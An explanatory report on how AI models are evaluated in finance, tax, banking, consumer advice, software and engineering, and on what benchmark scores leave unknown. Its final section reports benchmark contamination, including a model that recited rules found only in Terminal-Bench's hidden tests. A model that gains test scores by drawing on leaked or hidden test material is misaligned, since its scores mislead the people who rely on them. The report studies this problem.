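Researchers began with exams, as they did in medicine and law. NYU Stern describes earlier studies in which models easily passed the first two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam but struggled with the more analytical third. Later tests use material that analysts and lenders work with. In Vals AI's *TaxEval*, *MortgageTax* and *CorpFin*, the model answers questions about facts or documents it is given, while in *Finance Agent v2* and *Tax Agent Bench* it uses tools to do its own research.

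| Test and date | What the model gets | How the answer is graded | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxEval, September 2026 | A written tax question | A model compares the answer and reasoning with an expert's | 80.38%, Muse Spark 1.2 |
| MortgageTax, September 2026 | Images of a property tax certificate | A program extracts the answers, which must match the labels | 72.06%, Claude Opus 5 |
| CorpFin, August 2026 | A question and pages from a loan contract | A model compares the answer with an expert's | 73.19%, Claude Opus 5 |
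| Finance Agent v2, June 2026 | A question about public companies and six tools | Three models check it against a rubric | 57.86%, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Tax Agent Bench, September 2026 | A corporate tax question and five tools | A model checks it against a rubric and checks the citations | 77.64%, Claude Fable 5.1 |

Vals AI has retired the first three tests as saturated, even though the best models still miss 20% to 28% of the marks. On TaxEval, GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.53%, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.78%. Models improved greatly on other tests over that period, so faults in the test probably explain some of the missed marks.

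In an example published by Vals AI, Michael is married, files jointly, and has an income of $300,000 in 2023 before investments. He also earns $20,000 in interest from corporate bonds and $15,000 from his own state's municipal bonds, and makes a $40,000 profit on a work of art. The question is how much tax he owes on his investments, and the reference answer is $18,280. That is the sum of 24% of the corporate interest ($4,800), 28% of the profit on the art ($11,200), and a 3.8% surtax on both ($2,280). The municipal interest is tax-free.

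The reference answer appears to be $1,600 too high. US law caps the tax rate on profits from art at 28%, and people in lower tax brackets pay less. Michael's taxable income can't exceed $360,000, and the 24% bracket for married couples ran to $364,200 that year, so he should pay 24% on the art as well. His total would be $16,680, and a model that gave this answer would lose the marks. This one example suggests that even a perfect tax adviser might not score 100%, though it doesn't show how many of the private test questions are faulty.

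In MortgageTax, the model reads the tax year, county and parcel number from a certificate and calculates the annual tax by following instructions in the prompt. For example, an owner might have paid $4,000 last year in two halves, while the certificate shows $2,100 so far this year. Because $2,100 is more than 25% below last year's total, the model should assume a second payment is still to come and answer $4,200. The test therefore measures how well a model reads documents and follows instructions more than it measures tax knowledge.

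Vals AI listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 79.2% on this test in 2025, but at 66.85% in the September 2026 table. The test or the way Vals AI ran it must have changed, since the model presumably didn't get worse. The 12-point drop is more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the current leader.

Models with similar scores on MortgageTax can also differ widely on closely related work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within 2 points of one another on MortgageTax. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, tested the same three models on mortgage tasks such as matching payroll deposits to employers and flagging large deposits. Gemini and GPT-5.5 got about 77% exactly right, while Sonnet got 51.4%.

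CorpFin has 858 private test questions about 43 credit agreements, the contracts under which banks lend to large companies. These contracts often run to more than 200 pages. The model gets either the relevant pages only, about 80 pages of the contract, or as much of it as the model can take in. Some questions require a single number and others a judgment, such as whether the contract defines earnings in an unusual way. CorpFin tracked progress better than TaxEval, since GPT-4o scored 45.92% on it, 27 points below Claude Opus 5. Some of that gain may be because newer models can take in more of the contract.

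### Research across company filings

Vals AI designed Finance Agent v2 to match the work of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The model has two hours per question and can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. Each rubric has weighted checks, and an answer that fails any "dealbreaker" check scores zero.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's 57.86% includes partial credit. The strongest models got everything right on only about 46% of questions. Scores also varied by type of work. The best were above 70% for analyzing earnings reports and for general questions about filings, but no higher than 23% for financial modeling and for comparing the prices paid in past takeovers.

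Financial modeling is hard partly because a small error in an input can cause a much larger error in the result. Suppose a company will generate $100 million in cash next year, that amount will grow by 3% a year forever, and an analyst discounts future cash at 8% a year. The company is worth 100/(0.08 − 0.03) = $2,000 million. If the analyst assumes 2% growth instead, the value falls by 17%, to $1,667 million. On one modeling question, GPT-5.4 Nano produced figures close to the targets but failed most of the checks.

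Other lost marks are more debatable. US health insurers owe their customers rebates if they spend too little of their premiums on care, and one question was whether Centene had to pay any in 2020 or 2025. The rubric's answer was that it owed none in either year. The model replied that Centene owed none if treated as a single company-wide plan, but that the rules apply plan by plan and a subsidiary had to pay $87.5 million in Missouri in 2025. This response scored 60%. If the Missouri payment is real, many clients would prefer the model's answer to the rubric's.

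The previous version, Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, had a top score of 64.37% in May 2026. The newer version has harder questions and stricter rules on rounding, so its lower top score doesn't mean models got worse.

Partial credit makes an even larger difference on Vals AI's corporate tax test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.64% with it but met every requirement on only 49.22% of questions. Failing one requirement can also reduce a model's score on a question to zero. Twelve of the 18 models scored zero on a question about whether New York and California refund a tax credit that is larger than a business partner's tax bill. Eleven of them did so because they failed a check on how New York treats partners with credits from several businesses.

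Fable 5.1's answers averaged 2,366 words, compared with 601 for the experts' reference answers. A tax manager who has to check every statement would lose some of the time the model saved.

### Why 60% to 90% is not a level of readiness

Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that leading models score 60% to 90% on tests in professional domains such as tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The range combines tests with different inputs and grading rules, and the same set of answers can score 78% or 49% depending on whether partial credit counts. The tests also supply the questions, whereas much of an analyst's job is deciding what to ask, so the scores don't measure how much of the work models can do.

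The usefulness of a score depends on how easily someone can check the answer. An analyst looking for one clause in a 200-page contract may save an hour with a model that is right 73% of the time, because checking the clause it finds takes a minute. A mortgage lender processing certificates without staff would find a similar score useless, since it couldn't tell which certificates the model had misread. The low finance scores on PRBench and GDPx are another reason not to treat the AI Index range as a general level of ability.

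### Customer service at a bank

A bank's customer-service agent has to find the right policy and then carry it out. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated financial technology company with about 700 internal documents. The test, also known as τ³-Banking, is part of *τ³-Bench*, a set of tests from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

In an invented example, a customer asks the bank to refund a $35 overdraft fee. The agent must find the refund policy for that type of account, check whether the customer has already had a refund this year, and enter the refund only if the policy allows it. The agent passes if the account ends up in the state the policies require, regardless of how the conversation went. According to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), an average task involves 18.6 documents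 and 9.5 tool calls.

GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% in May. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranks the newer Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Progress has been fast, even if some of the difference comes from a change of tester. Shi and colleagues found that agents had trouble both retrieving the right documents and reasoning about complicated policies, so a better search tool alone wouldn't fix the problem.

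Many bank customers only want to know their balance or replace a card, so an agent that scores 51% wouldn't necessarily fail half of them. Wrongly refusing a $35 refund and closing the wrong account also count equally as failures in the score. Before deploying an agent, a bank would need to know how often the agent makes a wrong change instead of passing the customer to staff.

### Advice to the public

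The most widely reported test of consumer advice is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026). Saturn put each of 121 UK questions about pensions, tax, debt, mortgages and other money matters to 18 models five times. On average, 57% of the answers were wrong or incomplete. The figure was 88% for hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures.

Randall (2026) explains in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that an answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Under this demanding standard, a model that met each of a question's eight requirements 90% of the time would pass only 43% of the time, which happens to be the average in the study. Even on easy questions that needed no calculation, models passed only 54% of the time.

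Randall's breakdown of the failures implies that about 32 of every 100 answers failed mainly because something was missing. Three or four failed because the model invented a rule, about one because it used an outdated rule, and the other 20 or so for other reasons. The headline figure therefore overstates how often models told people something false, but leaving out a tax deadline, for example, can still be costly.

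The average also depends on which models Saturn chose. It excludes one retired model and covers 17 others, including small, free models and the top paid models. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%.

| Model | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 | 82% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026 | 73% | Not reported |
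| Grok 4.5 | 59% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% | 67% |

The figures for Gemini and Grok come from Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test, so the average is out of date for people who pay for the latest assistant. It may still be a fair guide for people who use free assistants, and those people often can't afford an adviser.

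Saturn sells AI tools to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots. Its chief executive wants the UK regulator to regulate those chatbots. Saturn also wrote the questions and decided what counted as a complete answer. A human adviser who had to reply in one message without asking for more information might fail many of the questions too.

In an academic test described by MIT Sloan, 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and researchers put these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated the results of following the advice from age 22 to 89, and compared them with the results of good decisions according to an economic model. The assistants adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. They also let investments drift from the planned mix instead of recommending trades to restore it. More structured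 requests led to better advice, although the assistants still recommended too few of these trades.

Experts interviewed by NPR in August 2026 said that AI can get the fundamentals right but may struggle with nuanced questions (Bisaha, 2026, *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*). This is compatible with Saturn's 54% on easy questions, because an expert may accept an answer that leaves out one required detail. Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell suggests using AI for budgeting and basic research, where people can check and correct the result (金融界, 2026, *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关*). She adds that some advisers have heard from clients who want to know whether unusual AI suggestions have caused problems.

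### How one wrong number becomes a large loss

Saturn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made a pension tax mistake that could have led to a £17,500 charge from the UK tax authority. A separate, hypothetical case shows how getting one number wrong can be so expensive.

In the 2025–26 tax year, most people in the UK could put up to £60,000 into a pension with tax relief. But someone who had started taking flexible, taxable withdrawals could put only £10,000 into the common type of pension whose value depends on investments. Suppose a woman who earns £110,000 withdrew £1,000 this way last year. She asks an AI assistant how much she can pay in, and it gives the usual limit of £60,000. She pays in £50,000, which is £40,000 over her limit, and owes 40% of the excess, or £16,000, in tax.

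The charge takes back the tax relief on the excess. She will usually pay tax on most of that money again when she withdraws it. A grader who saw only her question might well mark the assistant's answer correct, because she never mentioned the withdrawal.

### Circumstances the user doesn't mention

Saturn criticized models for telling people in debt to pay off the debts with the highest interest first. This is usually the cheapest approach for someone who can pay all their bills, but someone behind on rent or council tax who follows it could lose their home or face bailiffs. The question may not mention whether the person is behind on these bills, so a good assistant has to ask, and a test that accepts only one reply can't credit it for asking.

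Small differences in what people write can also have large effects. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that AI models gave women advice that would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer than men by retirement. The models generally didn't know the users' gender, so much of the difference probably came from how people phrased their questions. But the models also recommended fewer stocks to women when the prompts were identical. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected bias or reasonable assumptions, such as that women live longer.

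Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests directly whether an assistant asks for missing facts. A model fills in a US federal tax return for an invented person but is given only some of the facts. A simulated taxpayer has the rest but answers only the specific question asked, so a model that doesn't ask about medical bills, for example, won't be told about them.

Claude Opus 5.5 got all the key fields right in 64.0% of returns, the best result of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got 91.9% of the individual fields right, but its final tax outcome was wrong in 18% of returns. With only 55 cases, the margin of error is more than 10 points either way. Results with real taxpayers could be worse, just as the participants in Bean and colleagues' study did worse than simulated patients.

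### Investment results are mostly noise

Investment returns are an unreliable test of advice, because luck can easily make a good recommendation lose money or a reckless one double it. Suppose an assistant's portfolio beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. The portfolio would still do worse than the market in about 42% of years, and researchers would need about 100 years of results to distinguish its advantage from luck.

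Competitions between models have the same problem. In April 2026, the University of Hong Kong (HKU) began a live trading test of ten AI agents with $100,000 each. If ten agents had equal skill and their results varied independently by the amount in the example above, the luckiest would rank first after six months, typically about 11 points ahead of the group's average.

Researchers can instead grade whether advice suits the person's age, debts and need for cash, or they can simulate thousands of possible futures, as the study described by MIT Sloan did. Simulation removes much of the effect of luck but makes the result depend on the researchers' assumptions about returns, wages and taxes. If they assume that stocks will do very well, an assistant that recommends more stocks will look like a better adviser.

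## What do evaluations in engineering show?

In software, the best AI agents complete about two-thirds of a set of long, difficult technical tasks. Code that passes its tests may still be insecure or hard to maintain, however. In physical engineering, one current model can reproduce machine parts from pictures almost perfectly. On projects with drawings and schematics, the best model earns 57% of the credit for the harder requirements. None of these tests establishes that a part or a building would be strong enough.

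Results from software are weak evidence about the rest of engineering. A programmer can run a program thousands of times before releasing it and fix most mistakes afterwards, but a structural engineer can't test a floor by building it and trying again if it collapses. Some published scores don't separate the two. For example, Artificial Analysis' engineering index gives 35% of its weight to science and coding.

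### From passing tests to merging the change

SWE-bench, the best-known early test of AI coding, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on the model's repair. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if they were deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected many changes that passed the tests. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't do its job, broke other code, or was poorly written. Automatic tests are meant to catch the first two problems but not the third.

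The maintainers came from only three projects, and maintainers don't always agree. But the study shows that a SWE-bench score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition released in June 2026, uses the maintainer's decision as its standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading covers whether the change works, breaks anything, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. FrontierCode also runs the model's tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked.

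The maintainers marked some requirements as blockers, meaning they would refuse any change that failed one. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and other changes get partial credit for quality. The overall score is therefore never higher than the share of changes that passed every blocker.

The first two columns below are calculated from the scores Cognition published for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. They are approximate because Cognition used each model's best reasoning setting, which may differ between these sets.

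| Model, June 2026 | Easiest 50 tasks | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 87% | about 55% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 79% | about 28% | 3.8% |

Cognition emphasizes the 13.4% figure, but Opus did well on the easiest third of the tasks. Kimi, the best open model at the time, was close behind on those tasks and far behind on the rest. A company that mostly needs routine repairs could therefore draw a different conclusion from the same results than one that needs hard design changes.

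Newer models have replaced both models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks, so the June scores aren't a baseline for results on the new version.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it isn't a neutral evaluator, but it took unusual care over the grading. Task writers tried to pass with deliberately bad solutions, and wrote valid alternatives to check that the rubric wouldn't reject them. By Cognition's own count, FrontierCode wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

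According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone on a single issue, so its score, like the office test scores, may underestimate what it could do with a maintainer's comments.

### Upkeep and security

In one FrontierCode task, the model has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, so a test of what the program prints would pass.

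If another developer later changed the function to send warnings to a log file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the whole change scored zero, even though a person could probably correct it in a few minutes.

Tests are also poor at finding security problems, because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Suppose an assistant writes a login page that pastes whatever the user types into a database command. Tests with ordinary usernames would all pass, but an attacker who types database code instead of a name might be able to read every customer's records.

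Security isn't one of FrontierCode's six grading categories, although a maintainer could treat a known risk as a blocker. To find out whether AI-written code is secure, a company would have to attack it, for example by hiring people to break in. It would also have to follow a project through months of AI-written changes to see whether the code stays easy to maintain, since small inconsistencies like the one in the warnings can accumulate.

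### Long tasks at the command line

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line, where it can install programs, run code and change files. When the agent ends its attempt, automatic tests check the result. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which had 89 tasks. Version 4.0 has 66 harder tasks in software, machine learning, science, security, hardware and other areas, and gives the agent up to eight hours for each.

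On Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro led in late November 2026 with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so first and third place differ by about two tasks. If the tasks are a sample of the work a user cares about, each score has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

Version 4.1 has the same tasks but updated tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists Copilot Fusion first on that version with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both with 65.8%.

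Even automatic tests need a lot of maintenance. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers repaired the instructions, software or tests of 19 tasks. They also removed eight tasks, including two that the latest models always solved and two with published solutions. As with Epoch's office tasks, removing tasks that models always solve lowers the scores, so the 67.2% score doesn't measure the share of ordinary command-line work an agent can do.

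Terminal-Bench accepts any solution that passes its tests, however messy, so an agent could do well on it and still fail FrontierCode. A messy solution may be fine if someone will run it once and throw it away.

### Copying a mechanical part

Mechanical engineers draw parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores a part as a series of steps, such as drawing a circle, stretching it into a cylinder and cutting a hole. This lets an engineer change the diameter of the hole later without redrawing the rest. *BenchCAD*, published in May 2026, tests whether models can write these steps as a program.

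*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 programs for parts in 106 families, including gears, springs and drill bits. About half of the families follow published industrial standards. In the main task, the model receives views of a part from four sides and writes a program that reproduces it. In other tasks, it answers questions about a part or edits an existing program.

The tested models usually got the outer shape roughly right but missed fine details or used the wrong operations. For instance, they often replaced a twisted or curved form with a flat outline stretched in a straight line. The best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.318 out of 1 on a combined measure for the main task.

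Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, reports that the best BenchCAD score rose from the low 20s to 95.9% in eight months, with GPT-6 Astra setting the record in September. Early evidence that models were bad at CAD is therefore out of date, at least for copying a part from pictures.

A shape score of 95.9% doesn't mean that 95.9% of parts would work. One of *BenchCAD*'s main measures is overlap, the volume shared by the model's part and the true part divided by the volume filled by at least one of them. For example, a hypothetical steel plate is 100 by 100 by 10 mm and has four bolt holes, each 10 mm wide. If a model leaves out all four holes, the overlap is still 96.9%, but nobody can bolt the plate to anything. *BenchCAD* therefore includes a separate measure of fine details, and *CADBench* (2026), a similar test with 18,000 samples, uses six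 measures.

*BenchCAD*'s scoring also ignores a part's overall size, presumably because pictures without dimensions don't show it. A model that used inches instead of millimetres and made a bolt 25.4 times too large could still get full marks.

The score also may not carry over well to new kinds of part. Zhang and colleagues released their data in May, so later models may have trained on it. When they trained a small model on *BenchCAD*, it improved on familiar families of parts but much less on families left out of its training. Copying is also only a small share of an engineer's job, which usually starts with a requirement such as a load, a temperature or a price.

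### Construction drawings and building rules

Civil engineers and architects work from sets of drawings that combine lines, symbols, tables and notes. *DrawingVQA* (Jung, Fu and Golparvar-Fard, 2026) contains 92 questions, with expert answers, about 33 drawings approved for construction. GPT-4o answered 45 of them correctly (48.9%). The paper's supplement contrasts this with earlier studies in which the same model scored nearly 90% on construction certification exams.

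GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do much better. The gap between its two scores is more informative than either score alone, because it suggests that a model can answer questions about construction rules but be unable to find the relevant facts on a drawing. However, the drawing questions may have been harder than the exams, and with only 92 of them, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.

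Models also struggle with drawings of machine parts. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechVQA*, attribute the mistakes to crowded annotations, weak engineering knowledge and poor reasoning about how the views of a part fit together. Models can easily miss the one mark that determines the answer. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *AECV-Bench*, test whether models can count the objects on a drawing, which matters to a builder ordering doors.

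Checking compliance is harder still, because the rule and the design are often in different documents. *DesignQA* tests this with the rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition where students build racing cars. Nomic's *AEC Bench* uses real documents from public construction projects. Its 196 tasks range from questions about one sheet to comparisons across a whole project. Professional engineers and architects established the right answers.

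In one kind of task, the agent looks for conflicts between the drawings and the written specification. In a hypothetical case, the specification requires a door that resists fire for 90 minutes, but a table on the drawings lists a 60-minute door. In another kind of task, the agent checks whether the products a contractor proposes meet the requirements. Nomic also ranks its own agent as a leader on the test, so an independent run would be more convincing.

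Even if an agent found nine out of ten such conflicts, an engineer would still have to read the documents to find the tenth.

### The Multimodal Knowledge Agent test

Google DeepMind released the Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) test on 10 November 2026. It has 200 tasks, 20 of them in engineering and 20 in construction, and each would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presents it as a test of reasoning across complex visual material.

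A text question about a building rule might give the width of a door and ask whether it is wide enough. An MKA-style task might instead supply floor plans and a separate list of doors, and ask for a report on every door that is too narrow. The agent then has to work out which doors the rule applies to, match each one to the list, and present the result so that someone else can use it, whereas a text question leaves out most of these steps.

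Tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) come with an average of seven files each, including CAD drawings, scans and maps, and the agent usually has to produce a document, spreadsheet or marked-up image. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades the result against about 70 criteria, including basic ones that models should meet and harder ones that separate strong models from weak ones. On the harder criteria alone, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57%, Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%.

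*Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Google's technical paper that the top three models scored 73.3%, 71.9% and 71.0% when all the criteria were counted. Google's researchers consider the three models statistically indistinguishable on their main measure, but Claude Fable 5.2 cost $35.28 per task, about six times as much as Gemini 4 Carbon.

Visual design makes up 25% of the marks and factual accuracy the other 75%. A report with perfect design but only 60% of its facts right would score 70%, close to the best results so far. This weighting may be reasonable for a sales presentation, but an engineer would accept poor design to get the right dimensions.

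Fable led in engineering and Opus 5.5 in construction. Each field had 20 tasks, so those leads are weak evidence for choosing one model over the other. Google published the test even though a competitor came first, which is some reassurance that the test is fair.

### Demonstrations and measurements

In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI presents demonstrations involving a circuit board and a car transmission as examples of computer use, alongside filling in a tax form and formatting a legal document. The announcement also reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

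That result supports the claim that Astra is good at operating programs, which could include an engineer's design software. It doesn't show whether the transmission's gears could carry the engine's torque without breaking or overheating. The closest measurements are Astra's 95.9% on *BenchCAD*, for copying single parts, and its 69.3% on MKA, averaged over ten industries.

A demonstration can show that a system produced a particular result at least once, which is useful when people doubted it was possible, but it can't show how often the system succeeds. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, a company that lets it try ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to present. OpenAI may not have chosen its examples this way, but a viewer can't tell from a finished design.

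A demonstration would be stronger evidence if the company published the original request, the number of attempts and the design files. Other engineers could then build the circuit board and test whether it works.

OpenAI has since described engineering work with more at stake. *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* reports that OpenAI's models help its own hardware teams test ideas faster. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that the models had improved circuits used in its chip, Jalapeño.

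Chip design is the part of physical engineering most like software. Engineers can use a program to check that a new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one, and can estimate its speed before it is made. So a model's success with circuits is better evidence that it can do other work engineers can check by computer than that it can design bridges. Even in chips and hardware, a model may struggle with complete assignments, since the best overall score on GDPx, which includes both fields, is 19.3%.

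### A beam that is too small

None of these tests has a separate score for sizing calculations, in which an engineer works out how thick, wide or strong something must be. Errors in these calculations are dangerous because an unsafe answer can look ordinary.

Suppose a British engineer asks an assistant to choose a steel beam to support a room full of bookshelves in a US library. The beam spans 6 metres between simple supports, and the beams are 3 metres apart. The floor, including the beam, weighs 3.0 kilonewtons per square metre (a kilonewton is the weight of about 100 kilograms). The drawing gives the live load (people, furniture and books) as "150". A note on another sheet says loads are in pounds per square foot, but the assistant assumes kilograms per square metre.

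The greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is

M = wL² / 8

where w is the load per metre of beam and L is the span. Dividing M by the permitted stress in the steel, here 165 newtons per square millimetre, gives the section modulus the beam needs. This is a measure of how well the beam's shape resists bending.

| | Assistant's reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
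| Live load | 1.5 kN/m² | 7.2 kN/m² |
| Live load plus floor | 4.5 kN/m² | 10.2 kN/m² |
| Load per metre of beam | 13.5 kN/m | 30.6 kN/m |
| Greatest bending moment | 60.8 kN·m | 137.7 kN·m |
| Section modulus needed | 368 cm³ | 835 cm³ |

The assistant recommends a standard beam with a section modulus of 429 cm³. It calculates a stress of 142 newtons per square millimetre, below the limit of 165. The real stress with full shelves would be 321, and this steel starts to bend permanently at 250. The limit includes a safety factor of about 1.5, which is too small to cover a mistake that makes the real stress 2.3 times what the assistant calculated.

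The answer looks plausible because 1.5 kilonewtons per square metre is the usual live load for a house in Britain. The formula and arithmetic are also correct. A grader with a ten-item rubric might take off marks only for the live load and the final choice of beam, and give the assistant 80%.

A computer simulation of the beam wouldn't reveal the mistake if it used the assistant's load. It would calculate a stress of about 142 and appear to confirm the design. Simulation is useful for finding a wrong formula or an overlooked weak point, but it can't show that the shelves will be heavier than the load entered. Software that checks units wouldn't help either, because 150 kilograms per square metre has the right units for a load.

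An engineer who looked up the floor load for library stack rooms in the building code would catch the error, since US codes generally require 150 pounds per square foot. Checking only the permitted stress of the steel would not reveal it, and a British table for houses would make the wrong figure look right.

A second engineer who reads only the assistant's calculation could easily approve it. One who works out the load from the drawings would probably find the note about units, or at least notice that 150 kilograms, roughly the weight of two adults, is far too little for a square metre of full bookshelves. An inspection of the finished building might find nothing wrong, because the beam can support an empty floor. The beam would start to bend permanently only when the shelves held about 70% of the load the designers intended.

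## What does a good domain score leave unknown about safety?

A good domain score doesn't show how often an assistant will seriously harm the people who use it. Anyone who infers safety from the score assumes that the test questions resemble the questions people ask, that the product behaves like the tested model, that people use its answers sensibly, and that the remaining errors do little damage. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the score is accurate.

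### Test questions and real questions

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts looked for evidence of construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53% came with evidence of validity. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as those of "harmlessness", were open to dispute.

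At least 27% of the reviewed benchmarks included questions simply because they were easy to get, which can bias the results. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. The review predates GDPval, HealthBench and most of the other professional tests that companies now publish, many of which use more realistic tasks.

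Even realistic benchmark questions can come in the wrong proportions. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench, and compared them with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office.

| Purpose | Benchmark questions | Office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
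| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Fewer than 11% of the questions concerned children or people over 65, and 0.6% contained text copied from medical records. Seventy-three involved suicidal thoughts, but only nine of those came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes the conversational ones.

The mix of questions can change an average score considerably. Suppose an assistant answers 60% of questions about chronic conditions well and 90% of all others. It would score 88% if chronic conditions were as common as they are in the benchmarks, but 78% if they were as common as they are in doctors' offices.

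Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about how assistants do on the neglected subjects, not that they do worse. Office visits are also an imperfect standard, because people ask chatbots about things they would never book an appointment for. A company could get a better estimate by matching its test to its own users' conversations.

Some test questions are also faulty, though less often than the widely quoted figure of 42% suggests. Stanford HAI gives invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% for nine benchmarks. The figures come from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which used statistics to pick out suspicious questions for experts to check. The 42% is the share of invalid questions among the 50 most suspicious in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Truong and colleagues put the rate for GSM8K as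 a whole at about 5%. Even so, revising the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in the ranking.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training data, which is called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports unusually direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models, which had completed only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, in one case including the original typing error. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

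When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and ERNIE dropped from first to last of the four models. This correction is probably too harsh, since ERNIE might have answered some of those questions correctly without seeing them beforehand. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points, so the effect of contamination can vary widely between models.

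The same researchers also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November. One task in that benchmark asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions don't give the vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but the model listed all four when the researchers asked what its instructions were. In normal attempts at 63 tasks, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9, compared with 1 for its predecessor. A model identified these cases, so the count may be slightly off. First and third place on the benchmark were only about two tasks apart, so a few remembered rules could have decided the order.

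In medicine, memorization explains less of the score. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of them. But every model got most of its correct answers on questions it couldn't reconstruct.

Removing the answer options made a larger difference. Twelve models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. Part of this drop may come from questions that make little sense without their options, but it is still relevant to medical use because patients don't give an assistant a list of diagnoses to choose from.

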